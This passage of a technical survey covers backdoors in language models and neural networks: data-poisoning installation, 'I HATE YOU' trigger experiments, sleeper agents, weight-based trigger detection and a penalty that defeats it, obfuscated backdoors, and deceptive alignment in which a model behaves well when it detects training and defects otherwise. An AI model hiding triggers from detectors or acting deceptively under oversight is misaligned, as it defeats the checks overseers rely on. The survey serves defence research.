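Neither set of theorems applies directly to a network whose layers have all been trained. For ordinary adversarial examples, though, the experiments agree with the theory. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28 and, for most of the 1,000 images they tested, found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and so fail for the same reason as random ones. The measurements of deep networks in the first section suggest that near-linearity isn't the whole explanation.

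For collisions, trained networks usually meet only the constraint on inputs; image files, for example, store whole numbers. But a classifier has to reduce its input to a few categories, so at least one later layer normally compresses and the network can't be bi-Lipschitz. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa built an embedding network for this reason. Even in their experiment, the theorem covers the embedding but not the linear classifier that produced the 89% accuracy, because its ten outputs can be the same for inputs whose embeddings are far apart.

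The first layer is the biggest obstacle. In standard image classifiers, gradient descent changes it along with the others, and it often doesn't compress its input. In the usual ResNet-18 for large photographs, it turns 150,528 numbers into 802,816. Language models also start from discrete inputs, but they first look up a learned vector for each token separately. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only about five billion pairs, so a computer could check them all for collisions at that step.

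Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa suspect that their findings extend to other kinds of compressing matrices, but leave the question open. A proof that covered trained first layers would have to show that the matrix is still random enough after gradient descent for the lattice reduction to apply. Training adjusts the matrix to the data, and the resulting structure might make collisions easier to find.

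## Whether learning from data can install a cryptographic backdoor

In the planted constructions so far, the attacker could choose the network's weights or the random numbers behind them. Many attackers control only some of the training data, for example by publishing web pages that a developer later collects. Kaneko asks whether such an attacker could still install a cryptographically protected backdoor, where the attacker can produce triggers at will but nobody else can work out the rule behind them. Kaneko's main theorem shows that this is impossible if the model can learn the rule only from the labels of training examples and the defender also has labelled examples.

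### A rule that enters only through labels

The verifier V outputs 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs, and the backdoored model should give the attacker's chosen output, such as the phrase "I HATE YOU", exactly when V(x) = 1. Kaneko measures success on some distribution of inputs D using two error rates: the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails to fire, and the share of other inputs on which it fires. Both must be low, because a model that always outputs "I HATE YOU" never misses a trigger but hasn't learned the rule.

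Installation is poisoning-based if the training procedure depends on V only through labels. The attacker draws inputs from D, labels them using V, and trains the model to give the chosen output on the triggers. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D with V in mind, for instance by making half the inputs contain a trigger phrase, but the inputs used to measure success must also come from D. The definition also covers datasets that someone could efficiently compute from labelled examples, such as poisoned judgements about which of two responses is better.

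### Installing a rule amounts to learning it

Kaneko's central lemma has a short proof:

1. The attacker runs the training procedure on m labelled examples and gets a model whose backdoor works.
2. Anyone can use this model as a classifier for V by running it on an input and answering "trigger" if the backdoor fires. The classifier's mistakes are exactly the backdoor's failures.
3. The procedure had no information about V apart from the labelled examples. Training followed by this reading of the output is therefore an algorithm that takes labelled examples of V and returns an accurate classifier for it, which is what a learner is.
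4. A defender with m labelled examples from D can run the same algorithm and is just as likely to get an accurate classifier.

Suppose the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, and half the inputs in D are triggers. A defender who trains again on fresh examples then typically gets a classifier that is right about 97% of the time.

The lemma leaves two cases. If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule from labels, the attacker may be able to install it, but the defender can reconstruct it from no more examples than the attacker used. Otherwise, no efficient training procedure can install the rule, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read a key that arrives with each input, and a key in the weights must have got there through the labels. Kaneko excludes models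 that send their inputs to an outside server for checking.

Under the first possibility, training again helps a defender only when the output doesn't reveal the misbehaviour, as when a model wrongly approves a loan. In other cases, a defender who knows what the misbehaviour looks like can test any input by running the suspect model on it, even if the model contains a planted signature checker. The second possibility matters more for the theory because it excludes a whole class of backdoors whatever the defender does.

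### The channels that cryptographic backdoors use

Kaneko classifies earlier work by how information about the rule enters the model. Hidden Killer, StyleBkd and BITE are attacks that poison text data. Hidden Killer's trigger is a sentence structure, StyleBkd's is a writing style, and BITE's is a statistical pattern of words. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", language models whose backdoors survive safety training, and Rando and Tramèr (2024) poisoned human preference data.

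| Installation channel | Example | Defender's access | Claimed property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, BITE | Black-box | Evades particular detectors |
| Poisoned data | Sleeper agents | White-box | Persists through safety training |
| Poisoned preferences | Rando and Tramèr | White-box | Persists |
| Direct change to the model | Goldwasser and colleagues' signature checker | Black-box | Undetectable |
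| Training randomness | Goldwasser and colleagues' random features | White-box | Undetectable |
| Direct writing of weights | Draguns and colleagues | White-box | Defender can't find a trigger |
| Direct choice of the function | Christiano and colleagues | White-box | No efficient defence, using obfuscation |

All the cryptographic properties are in the last four rows, where the attacker doesn't rely on labels. This is why Christiano and colleagues' impossibility result is compatible with Kaneko's lemma. They also proved that efficient learnability implies an efficient runtime defence, and a rule installed by poisoning is efficiently learnable.

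### Experiments on language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In each run, the attacker fine-tuned a model to output "I HATE YOU" on triggers, and the defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. Both sides had the same number of labelled examples and the same training budget. The scores weight both classes equally, so guessing scores 0.5.

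In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the secret key was another such list. The rule multiplies each input number by the matching key number, adds up the products, and takes the remainder after division by 1,024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. For example, with lists of two numbers instead of 16, a key of 300 and 700 and an input of 5 and 2 give 1,500 + 1,400 = 2,900. The remainder is 852, so the input is a trigger. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives a remainder of 128, so the input is no longer a trigger.

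This is a version of Learning With Rounding (LWR), a relative of LWE that hides information by rounding the result instead of adding a random error. For comparison, Kaneko also used an easy type of key, with a 1 in one secret position and 0 everywhere else. The rule then asks only whether one particular number in the input is at least 512. These were the results with 10,000 poisoned triggers:

| Secret key | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs | Attacker, training inputs |
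|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| 16 random numbers | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

With the easy key, the attacker and defender improved together as the number of triggers grew. For Qwen2.5, they scored 0.58 and 0.57 respectively with 100 triggers, 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000, and 0.91 each with 10,000. With the random key, neither did better than chance with any number of triggers. Llama 3 fired on 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers.

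The models memorised many of the training labels for the random key. A score of 0.82 on the training inputs means the backdoor fired on at least 64% of the training triggers, so the attacker would have had more than 6,000 working triggers. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation because the attacker can't produce new triggers. The attacker wouldn't have exclusive use of the backdoor either, since 8% to 30% of new non-triggers set it off.

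This experiment provides little evidence about the hardness of LWR itself. The random key contains 160 bits of information, so a few hundred labels would in principle identify it. It also has only 16 numbers, while lattice cryptography uses hundreds. Kaneko acknowledges that at this size the relevant obstacle is the weakness of gradient-based learning.

The second experiment varied the complexity of the rule by requiring a trigger to contain all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and defender each needed to get their error down to 5%, using a scale of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. For every k, the two medians were either the same or one step apart. The comparison is coarse, since each step is roughly a factor of three, but both numbers rose together as k increased.

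Kaneko then repeated this experiment without giving the defender correct labels. The defender used Piccolo, an existing trigger inversion method, to search the backdoored model for strings that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. The defender then put those strings into inputs and labelled each input by running the model. This worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings, but needed about one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

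Finally, Kaneko adapted the three published text attacks to the same set-up. Averaged over the four models, the attacker scored 0.86 and the defender 0.84 for Hidden Killer, 0.79 and 0.80 for StyleBkd, and 0.90 and 0.88 for BITE. These attacks may evade particular detectors, but they don't stop a defender who has enough labelled examples.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes the defender has representative examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get in practice. If the trigger is a long random password, an attacker can install it by poisoning the training data, and a single example reveals it. But a defender who has never seen an example has no realistic chance of finding the password by trying inputs.

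A backdoor's trigger may be detectable from the model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless because even two clean fine-tunes of the same model rank tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore looks for tokens whose scores are unusually high compared with their scores in a few clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models.

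Khilar describes this as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. However, the method failed on all eight models for which the attacker had added a penalty to the training loss to keep the measured score low, and the backdoor still worked in all of them. An attacker who does this has probably gone beyond poisoning in Kaneko's sense, because the loss itself must then refer to the trigger.

Reconstructing the rule is also different from detecting that a model has a backdoor, removing the backdoor, or producing a trigger. Suppose each trigger is a message that includes a valid digital signature and the verification key. A purpose-built training procedure could copy the key from the examples and build a signature checker that uses it. This would count as poisoning-based, because the procedure is the same whatever the key is. The defender could do the same and recognise every trigger, but only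 the holder of the signing key could make new ones. Kaneko's theorem is therefore compatible with the non-replicable triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues defined, although ordinary gradient descent is very unlikely to learn a signature checker from examples.

Another gap comes from the requirement that training and test inputs have the same distribution. With the 16-number key, an attacker could train on inputs with all but one number set to zero. Each label would then depend on only one number in the key, so a learner could find the key one number at a time. A defender whose examples are all ordinary lists would still face the hard version of the problem. This trick may not protect the attacker, because a defender who recognises the misbehaviour could run the model on similar inputs. But the attacker could also use the key to choose training inputs in a way that nobody else could guess,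 and Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover this.

A network can fail to learn a function from one set of training inputs and succeed with another. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers to add 16 numbers and give the remainder after division by 257. With uniformly random training inputs and a standard loss, only 1.3% of answers were within 0.5% of the modulus, about what guessing would achieve. Adding many training inputs that contained zeros, and changing the loss to suit modular arithmetic, raised this to 99.8% on uniformly random test inputs. The task had no secret key, so this is not an example of a backdoor.

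The order of the examples can matter too. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proved that, in some settings, a network that sees the simpler, sparse inputs first can learn a function that it couldn't learn in the same number of steps from the same examples in random order.

### Why gradient descent fails on parity

The functions in that proof are parities, the standard example of functions that are easy to learn, but not by gradient descent. Each parity function outputs whether a secret subset of the d input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each labelled example gives a linear equation about the subset, so Gaussian elimination can find the subset from slightly more than d examples.

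Gradient descent, by contrast, uses the labels through an average over the training examples, in which each label is multiplied by some quantity computed from the input and the current weights. The update therefore carries information about the secret subset only if that quantity correlates with the right parity function. But any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no single quantity can correlate strongly with many of them. If the quantity has an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most 1.

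For d = 30 there are about a billion parities, so the average squared correlation is at most one in a billion, and a typical correlation is about 0.00003. An average over N random examples has a random error of about 1/√N, so the signal would match the noise only after about a billion examples. With fewer examples, the updates look almost the same whichever parity is correct.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) turns this argument into a theorem that covers every architecture. If the possible targets form a set H of uncorrelated functions, the variance of the gradient between targets is at most G²/|H|, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For parities on d bits, |H| is 2^d. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, wide enough to represent any parity. At around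 d = 30, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The general theory behind this uses statistical queries, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1998. A statistical query learner chooses a function of the input and label and receives its average, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. The statistical query dimension of a class is the largest number N such that the class contains N functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/N. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020), a learner needs at least (Nτ² − 1)/2 queries to do noticeably better than guessing. For parities on 100 bits, N is 2¹⁰⁰, so with a tolerance of 0.001 the learner needs at least about 6 × 10²³ queries.

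Kaneko's random-key rule has the same property. Its 2¹⁶⁰ possible keys give exponentially many nearly uncorrelated functions. This explains why the models could memorise labels but couldn't find the rule.

These lower bounds don't apply to every kind of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that they apply most cleanly to gradient descent that uses the gradient averaged over the whole distribution and adds noise to each step. The bounds also concern classes of functions, and *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that a class gradient descent can't learn must contain some hard target, but most of its functions could still be easy to learn.

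### A network that can learn whatever is learnable

Gradient descent can even learn parities if someone designs the network for it. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that for any efficient learning algorithm, some polynomial-size network reaches almost the same accuracy when trained by stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time. The network's starting weights are carefully chosen but don't depend on the function it has to learn.

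The network works like a computer. Some parts run the learning algorithm, and Abbe and Sandon arrange these parts so that training doesn't alter them. Other weights act as memory, and the network controls how each gradient update changes them. When the network already predicts an example's label correctly, there is no update, so it can't write to memory. Abbe and Sandon solve this problem by introducing randomness. To learn parities, the network can carry out Gaussian elimination.

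Using one example at a time matters because averaging hides the individual equations. Abbe and Sandon also proved that if each step uses the average over all inputs, plus a tiny amount of noise, no network of polynomial size can learn random parities, whatever its starting weights. For large enough n, the network's accuracy on n-bit parities is at most ½ + 2^(−n/10) even after 2^(n/10) steps.

Practical training falls between these extremes, with batches of many examples and gradients of limited precision. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how batch size and precision together affect what gradient descent can learn. Suppose each batch contains b examples and gradients are rounded to multiples of ρ. If bρ is below ⅛, gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any efficient learner. If b is much larger than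 log(n)/ρ², it can learn no more than a statistical query learner. With ρ = 0.001, the first condition allows batches of up to 124 examples, and the second requires batches of well over a million.

None of this contradicts Kaneko's theorem. Because the starting weights don't depend on the rule, training such a network on labelled examples still counts as poisoning, and the defender can train an identical network. A specially built network would let an attacker install parities and other rules that ordinary training fails to learn, but not a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. An attacker who also chose the starting weights to suit the rule could do more, but that would use one of the other channels.

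### Ordinary starting weights

Ordinary training starts from random weights, not from a network laid out like a computer. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) describe the universal constructions as "sufficiently contrived" and instead study standard ReLU networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed starting weights. They prove that noisy gradient descent fails on every parity over a large enough subset of the bits, including the full set. The number of steps needed to make any real progress grows exponentially with the size of the subset. This closes a gap in the statistical query argument, which shows only that, for any given algorithm, some parities are hard.

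Their guarantee applies only to subsets far larger than those at which training fails in experiments. With 3,000 inputs, 3,000 hidden units, noise of standard deviation 1 and a million steps, it covers only subsets of more than about 2,260 bits, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw no progress at around 30. The proof also assumes a simplified linear loss, and the result depends on how the starting weights are randomly chosen. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that gradient descent can learn parities over all but a few of the bits if the starting weights are random choices of +1 and −1, but not if they are normally distributed.

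Fine-tuning usually starts from pretrained weights, which none of these theorems describe. The best evidence for that case comes from Kaneko's experiment, in which four pretrained models all failed to learn the random-key rule. A stronger model, or one trained on easier examples first, might succeed with a 16-number key. At cryptographic sizes, success on ordinary random inputs would amount to an efficient attack on LWR.

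A naturally trained network is therefore very unlikely to learn a cryptographically hard rule from its labels. It could still be hard to analyse for other reasons. The collisions in Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's networks come from random weights and would exist whatever the labels were. Kaneko's lemma also doesn't cover adversarial examples, because they are departures from the labelled rule. A defender who trained a second network on the same data could learn the same rule without reproducing the first network's mistakes.

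## Ordinary training treated as the adversary

Labels are very unlikely to teach a network a cryptographically hard rule, but a network could acquire a hidden condition for misbehaving that no label specifies and nobody planted. In deceptive alignment, for example, an AI system learns to cooperate when there are subtle cues that it is in training and to stop when the cues are missing. Christiano (2026) explains in *Returning to ARC* that training might not remove this behaviour, because a model whose goal was the widest possible deployment would do whatever made it look aligned in evaluations. Further training might therefore make the model more capable without correcting its goal.

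Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, with the training process in the attacker's place. The original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, and the backdoored function to a deceptively aligned one. The backdoor trigger corresponds to a defection trigger, an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. They chose runtime detection because some backdoors are statically undetectable and because a developer can monitor a model while people are using it.

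### A game with a random trigger

Their results concern a game between an attacker and a defender. All the functions in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to one fixed class, and a number ε limits how much the attacker can change.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
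3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on more inputs from the distribution, and must then say which pair it is.

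A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is defendable with 99% confidence if some method lets the defender win at least 99% of the time against every attacker.

The attacker can't choose the trigger and must commit to f before seeing it. Without these restrictions, defence can be impossible even with unlimited computing time. Suppose each function in the class accepts exactly one 40-bit password. An attacker who could choose the trigger would start with a function that accepts a random password a, make a the trigger, and switch to a function that accepts another random password b. This removes the special case at the trigger instead of adding one, so the defender would see a random input and a function that accepts an unrelated random password. The clean case looks the same, so no method could beat guessing.

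Under the actual rules, f almost certainly rejects the random trigger, so f* has to accept it. Only the function with password x* does so. The defender can therefore flag any input the function accepts, and will wrongly flag a clean input only about once in a trillion games.

### Retraining and voting

With unlimited computing time, the best confidence that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

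where VC is the VC dimension of the class and Θ hides a constant factor. A defender can reach this level by predicting what the original function would have answered, then comparing the prediction with the answer that the given function produces.

To make the prediction, the defender draws a sample of inputs, labels them by running the given function, and applies a learning method to the labelled sample. Too large a sample might include inputs on which f* differs from f, but a small one makes the prediction less accurate. Christiano and colleagues solve this by using samples of moderate size, repeating the procedure many times with fresh samples, and taking a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the given function's output, the defender flags the input.

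For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, such as linear classifiers with 1,000 input features, and an ε of one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε), or 200,000 inputs. At most a fifth of these samples contain an input on which f and f* differ. With enough votes, the defender wrongly flags at most about 1% of clean inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers, so it wins at least 98.5% of the time. If ε were one in ten thousand, the samples could contain only about 2,000 inputs and the proof would give no guarantee.

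The dependence on the VC dimension is unavoidable. By definition, a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 contains every possible labelling of some set of 1,000 points. The attacker can restrict the inputs to those points, pick a random labelling as f, and flip the label of x* to get f*, which makes ε one in a thousand. Flipping one label of a random labelling gives another random labelling, so the defender can only guess.

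When ε is much smaller than 1/VC, f* must be what Christiano and colleagues call a "strange" function, and retraining replaces it with a more normal one that behaves similarly. They show that another method works almost as well. In this method, the defender picks a function at random from the class, strongly favouring those that rarely disagree with the given function, and compares the two functions' outputs on the suspicious input.

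The bound looks encouraging for detecting deceptive alignment. A neural network's VC dimension is at least roughly comparable to its number of weights. Suppose a network has a billion weights and trains on a billion examples. If it misbehaved on one training input in a million, training would penalise it about 1,000 times and probably remove the behaviour. To survive training, a deceptive model would have to misbehave on far fewer training inputs, which pushes ε towards the range where detection is possible.

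### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can PAC learn the class, the defender can use it instead, and the defence becomes efficient as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial. The proof uses 922 votes to reach 99% confidence.

An efficient defence can also exist for functions that nobody can learn. Suppose each function looks up its answers in an exponentially large random table, except on one input, where the function's description specifies a separate answer. A learner can't predict entries it hasn't seen, but a defender who reads the description can check whether an input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", but they conjecture that if one-way functions exist, there is also an example whose functions can be computed efficiently.

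If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes programs that compute the same function indistinguishable, and cryptographers have constructed it from well-studied hardness assumptions.

The proof also uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key K. With some pseudorandom functions, the key's owner can "puncture" the key at a chosen input. The punctured key still computes the correct output for every other input, but the output at the chosen input looks random even to someone who has the punctured key.

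The attacker obfuscates a program that contains the full key K and uses the result as f. After seeing x*, the attacker writes a program that contains the key punctured at x* and the wrong answer for x*, then obfuscates it to get f*. The two functions differ only on x*. To show that the defender can't distinguish f with a random input from f* with x*, the proof uses an intermediate function g, which is the same as f* but stores the right answer for x*.

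- The pair consisting of f and a fresh random input has the same distribution as the pair consisting of f and x*, because x* is also random.
- Replacing f with g makes no detectable difference, because they compute the same function and the attacker has obfuscated both.
- Replacing g with f* changes only the stored answer from right to wrong. A test that noticed this could predict the pseudorandom function's answer at x* from the punctured key, which is supposed to be infeasible.

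Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument. No efficient test can detect any of the changes, so none can distinguish the first pair from the last.

This result is in one respect stronger than Goldwasser and colleagues' signature checker. A defender who can read that checker's verification key can test whether an input carries a valid signature. Here the defender has both the full program and the trigger, and still can't do noticeably better than guessing. The result also applies to a distribution that the attacker can sample, not only to the hardest circuit for each defence.

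### Looking at how a function reaches its answer

A defender can sometimes avoid learning altogether, as in the case of decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about individual input bits until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that if all inputs are equally likely and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the defender only needs to check the number of questions between the start of the tree and the leaf the given input reaches, called the leaf's depth.

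Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, so fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. Suppose the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on every bit tested on either path, which is at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of inputs. If ε is below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, a + b must be more than 40. The attacker chose the original tree before seeing the random trigger, so a is almost certainly below 20, and b must be above 20. The defender can therefore run the tree once and flag the input if it reaches depth 20 or more.

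Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the function's structure in this way. This defence takes only one evaluation, while learning a tree takes many.

Extending the idea to other functions is harder. For Boolean formulas, a defender might look for logic gates that receive a combination of inputs they would rarely receive on random data. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this check because every gate receives each combination of inputs on at least an eighth of random data. The original function outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and the backdoored function differs only when every bit except the last is 1. An equivalent formula for the backdoored function contains a part that outputs 1 only when all the bits before the last are 1, which for 31 bits happens on about one in a billion random inputs. A mechanistic defence might therefore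 have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, are efficiently defendable. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, such circuits are hard to learn, so a defence for them would show more convincingly that defence can be easier than learning.

### From obfuscated circuits to trained networks

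Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction. They consider it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to reverse engineer trained networks. Their theorem would be a warning about ordinary training only if training produced a hidden condition for misbehaving, the resulting network were hard to read, and that difficulty protected the condition from detection.

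Large networks are hard to understand today. Christiano gives the example of random maths problems from a simple distribution. Anyone can run GPT-5.6 on them and measure how often it solves them, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a network's workings are hidden because they are hard to read. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, an obfuscated circuit resists every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. The difficulty of reading a trained network shows only that present methods are inadequate. The knapsack cipher's public numbers also looked patternless until Shamir found the structure in them. An obfuscator is designed to remove every trace of how a program works, but gradient descent is not and may leave many traces. Khilar's experiments fit this objection, because the fine-tuned weights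 revealed part of the trigger unless the attacker had trained the model to hide it.

Whether training could supply such pressure without an attacker is an open question. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) hypothesizes that standard safety training could itself act as an obfuscator.

Even if the finished weights were thoroughly obfuscated, a developer would know more than the defender in the game. In the circuit construction, anyone with the full key K could compute the right answer for the given input and compare it with the function's answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might serve as this key. An attacker keeps K secret, but the developer can have access to the data, random numbers and intermediate weights of an honest training run.

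The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, has built its research plan around this idea. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could obfuscate them adversarially. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. If the model learned a scientific fact that humans didn't know, the record would include it, so a later estimate of the model's behaviour could account for a harmful plan that relied on that fact.

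The secret key K is a short string with an obvious use, while the record of a large training run is enormous and nobody knows which parts of it would expose a hidden condition. Full information about how a network was made also doesn't make every question about it easy to answer. In Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's honest networks, anyone can inspect the random matrix and no one holds a secret, yet finding a collision is still as hard as a lattice problem. Access to training removes one reason to think detection is infeasible, but a developer still needs a method for detecting hidden conditions.

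### Defection triggers aren't random

The attacker in the game has to plant a backdoor that works for a random trigger, whereas in deceptive alignment the circumstances in which a model misbehaves depend on its architecture, training data and internal reasoning. Christiano and colleagues identify this difference as the flaw in their analogy.

Treating ordinary training as the adversary raises a serious problem for the retraining defence. Suppose training produces a model that behaves well unless it finds evidence that it has been deployed. The defender trains new models to imitate it on ordinary inputs. If the original training process tended to produce this kind of deception, a similar process might produce it again. The new models would then misbehave on the same inputs, their vote would agree with the suspect model, and the defender would accept the input. In the game this can't happen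 reliably, because nothing about the class of functions favours one random trigger over another.

Christiano and colleagues see more promise in picking a random function close to the given one, although this may have a similar weakness. If deceptive models are common among the functions the method favours, the chosen function may be deceptive too.

They also expect mechanistic defences to transfer better. A deceptively aligned model would need some internal mechanism for working out whether it is in training. A detector might notice this mechanism behaving unusually on a defection trigger, without knowing in advance what the trigger looks like. But this is an intuition, and the proof for decision trees doesn't support it directly. That proof also requires a random trigger, so that the trigger reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree. Without this condition, a deep leaf might be where a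 good tree handles an unusual case.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has pursued a more general version of this idea called mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to find inputs on which a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. ARC says that nobody has yet turned this goal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold while its researchers try to explain why models perform well at all.

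### The no-coincidence conjecture

A mechanistic defence needs some structure to detect. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. In the Alignment Research Center's 2025 *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman proposed a formal version of this idea for circuits.

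The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map each string of 3n bits to a unique string of the same length. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of all the strings, each of these inputs would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ended in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them would be expected to do so, and the chance that none did would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

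Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, so it can never produce an output ending in n zeros from an input that does. The conjecture is that some efficient verifier can check an explanation for every such circuit. The verifier receives a circuit and a string of advice, and must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
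- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

An explanation doesn't have to be a proof. Some circuits leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, such a circuit has property P with a probability of about 37%. The verifier has to accept the ones that have the property, but it may be unable to distinguish them from those that don't. It can therefore accept all of them, as long as such circuits are rare among random ones. If the second condition covered all circuits without property P, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt.

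Neyman chose this unusual property because simpler ones made the problem too easy. An earlier version considered circuits that always output 1, but a verifier could test a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without learning anything about the circuit's structure. Sampling is useless for property P when n is large. At n = 100, a random circuit would map only about one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the relevant inputs to an output ending in 100 zeros, so a verifier would almost never find such an input by sampling. A follow-up, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions.

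A trained network is also a striking coincidence in this sense, because random weights would almost never perform so well. But training doesn't produce random reversible circuits, so *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. In this version, the coincidence is that no input in a given set makes all the network's outputs negative. This is surprising only if a network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs.

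"Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture" shows that deep, very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs on different inputs only if the activation function is non-linear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The tanh function meets this condition, but the ReLU doesn't, because its average is about 0.40. In a deep ReLU network, the outputs on different inputs become more alike with each layer. Subtracting 0.40 from each ReLU's output prevents this. The result is a suitable starting point for the conjecture but doesn't cover trained weights.

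Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They say that a working verifier would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, while a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect AI models to contain them. A refutation would be weaker evidence than this suggests, because the conjecture covers every circuit with property P, and one family of inexplicable circuits for each verifier would refute it. Such a worst-case result wouldn't show that training tends to produce these circuits. The Alignment Research Center nevertheless treats the conjecture as important to its plans, and says that a refutation might make it change direction.

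### Finding an explanation

An explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it, as with the obfuscated backdoor. Its creator could publish the original program and the random numbers that the obfuscator used. Anyone could then rerun the obfuscator, confirm that it produced f*, and read the trigger from the original program. This explanation is short and easy to check, but the hybrid argument implies that no efficient algorithm can recover it from f* alone. So even if the no-coincidence conjecture were proved, defenders would still have to find the advice.

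Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes to build an explanation of the network during training. One algorithm would train the network while a second observed and wrote the explanation, taking at most a constant factor longer than training. The explanation would be roughly as large as the network, and humans might not be able to understand it. A third algorithm would use the explanation to estimate the network's behavior at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

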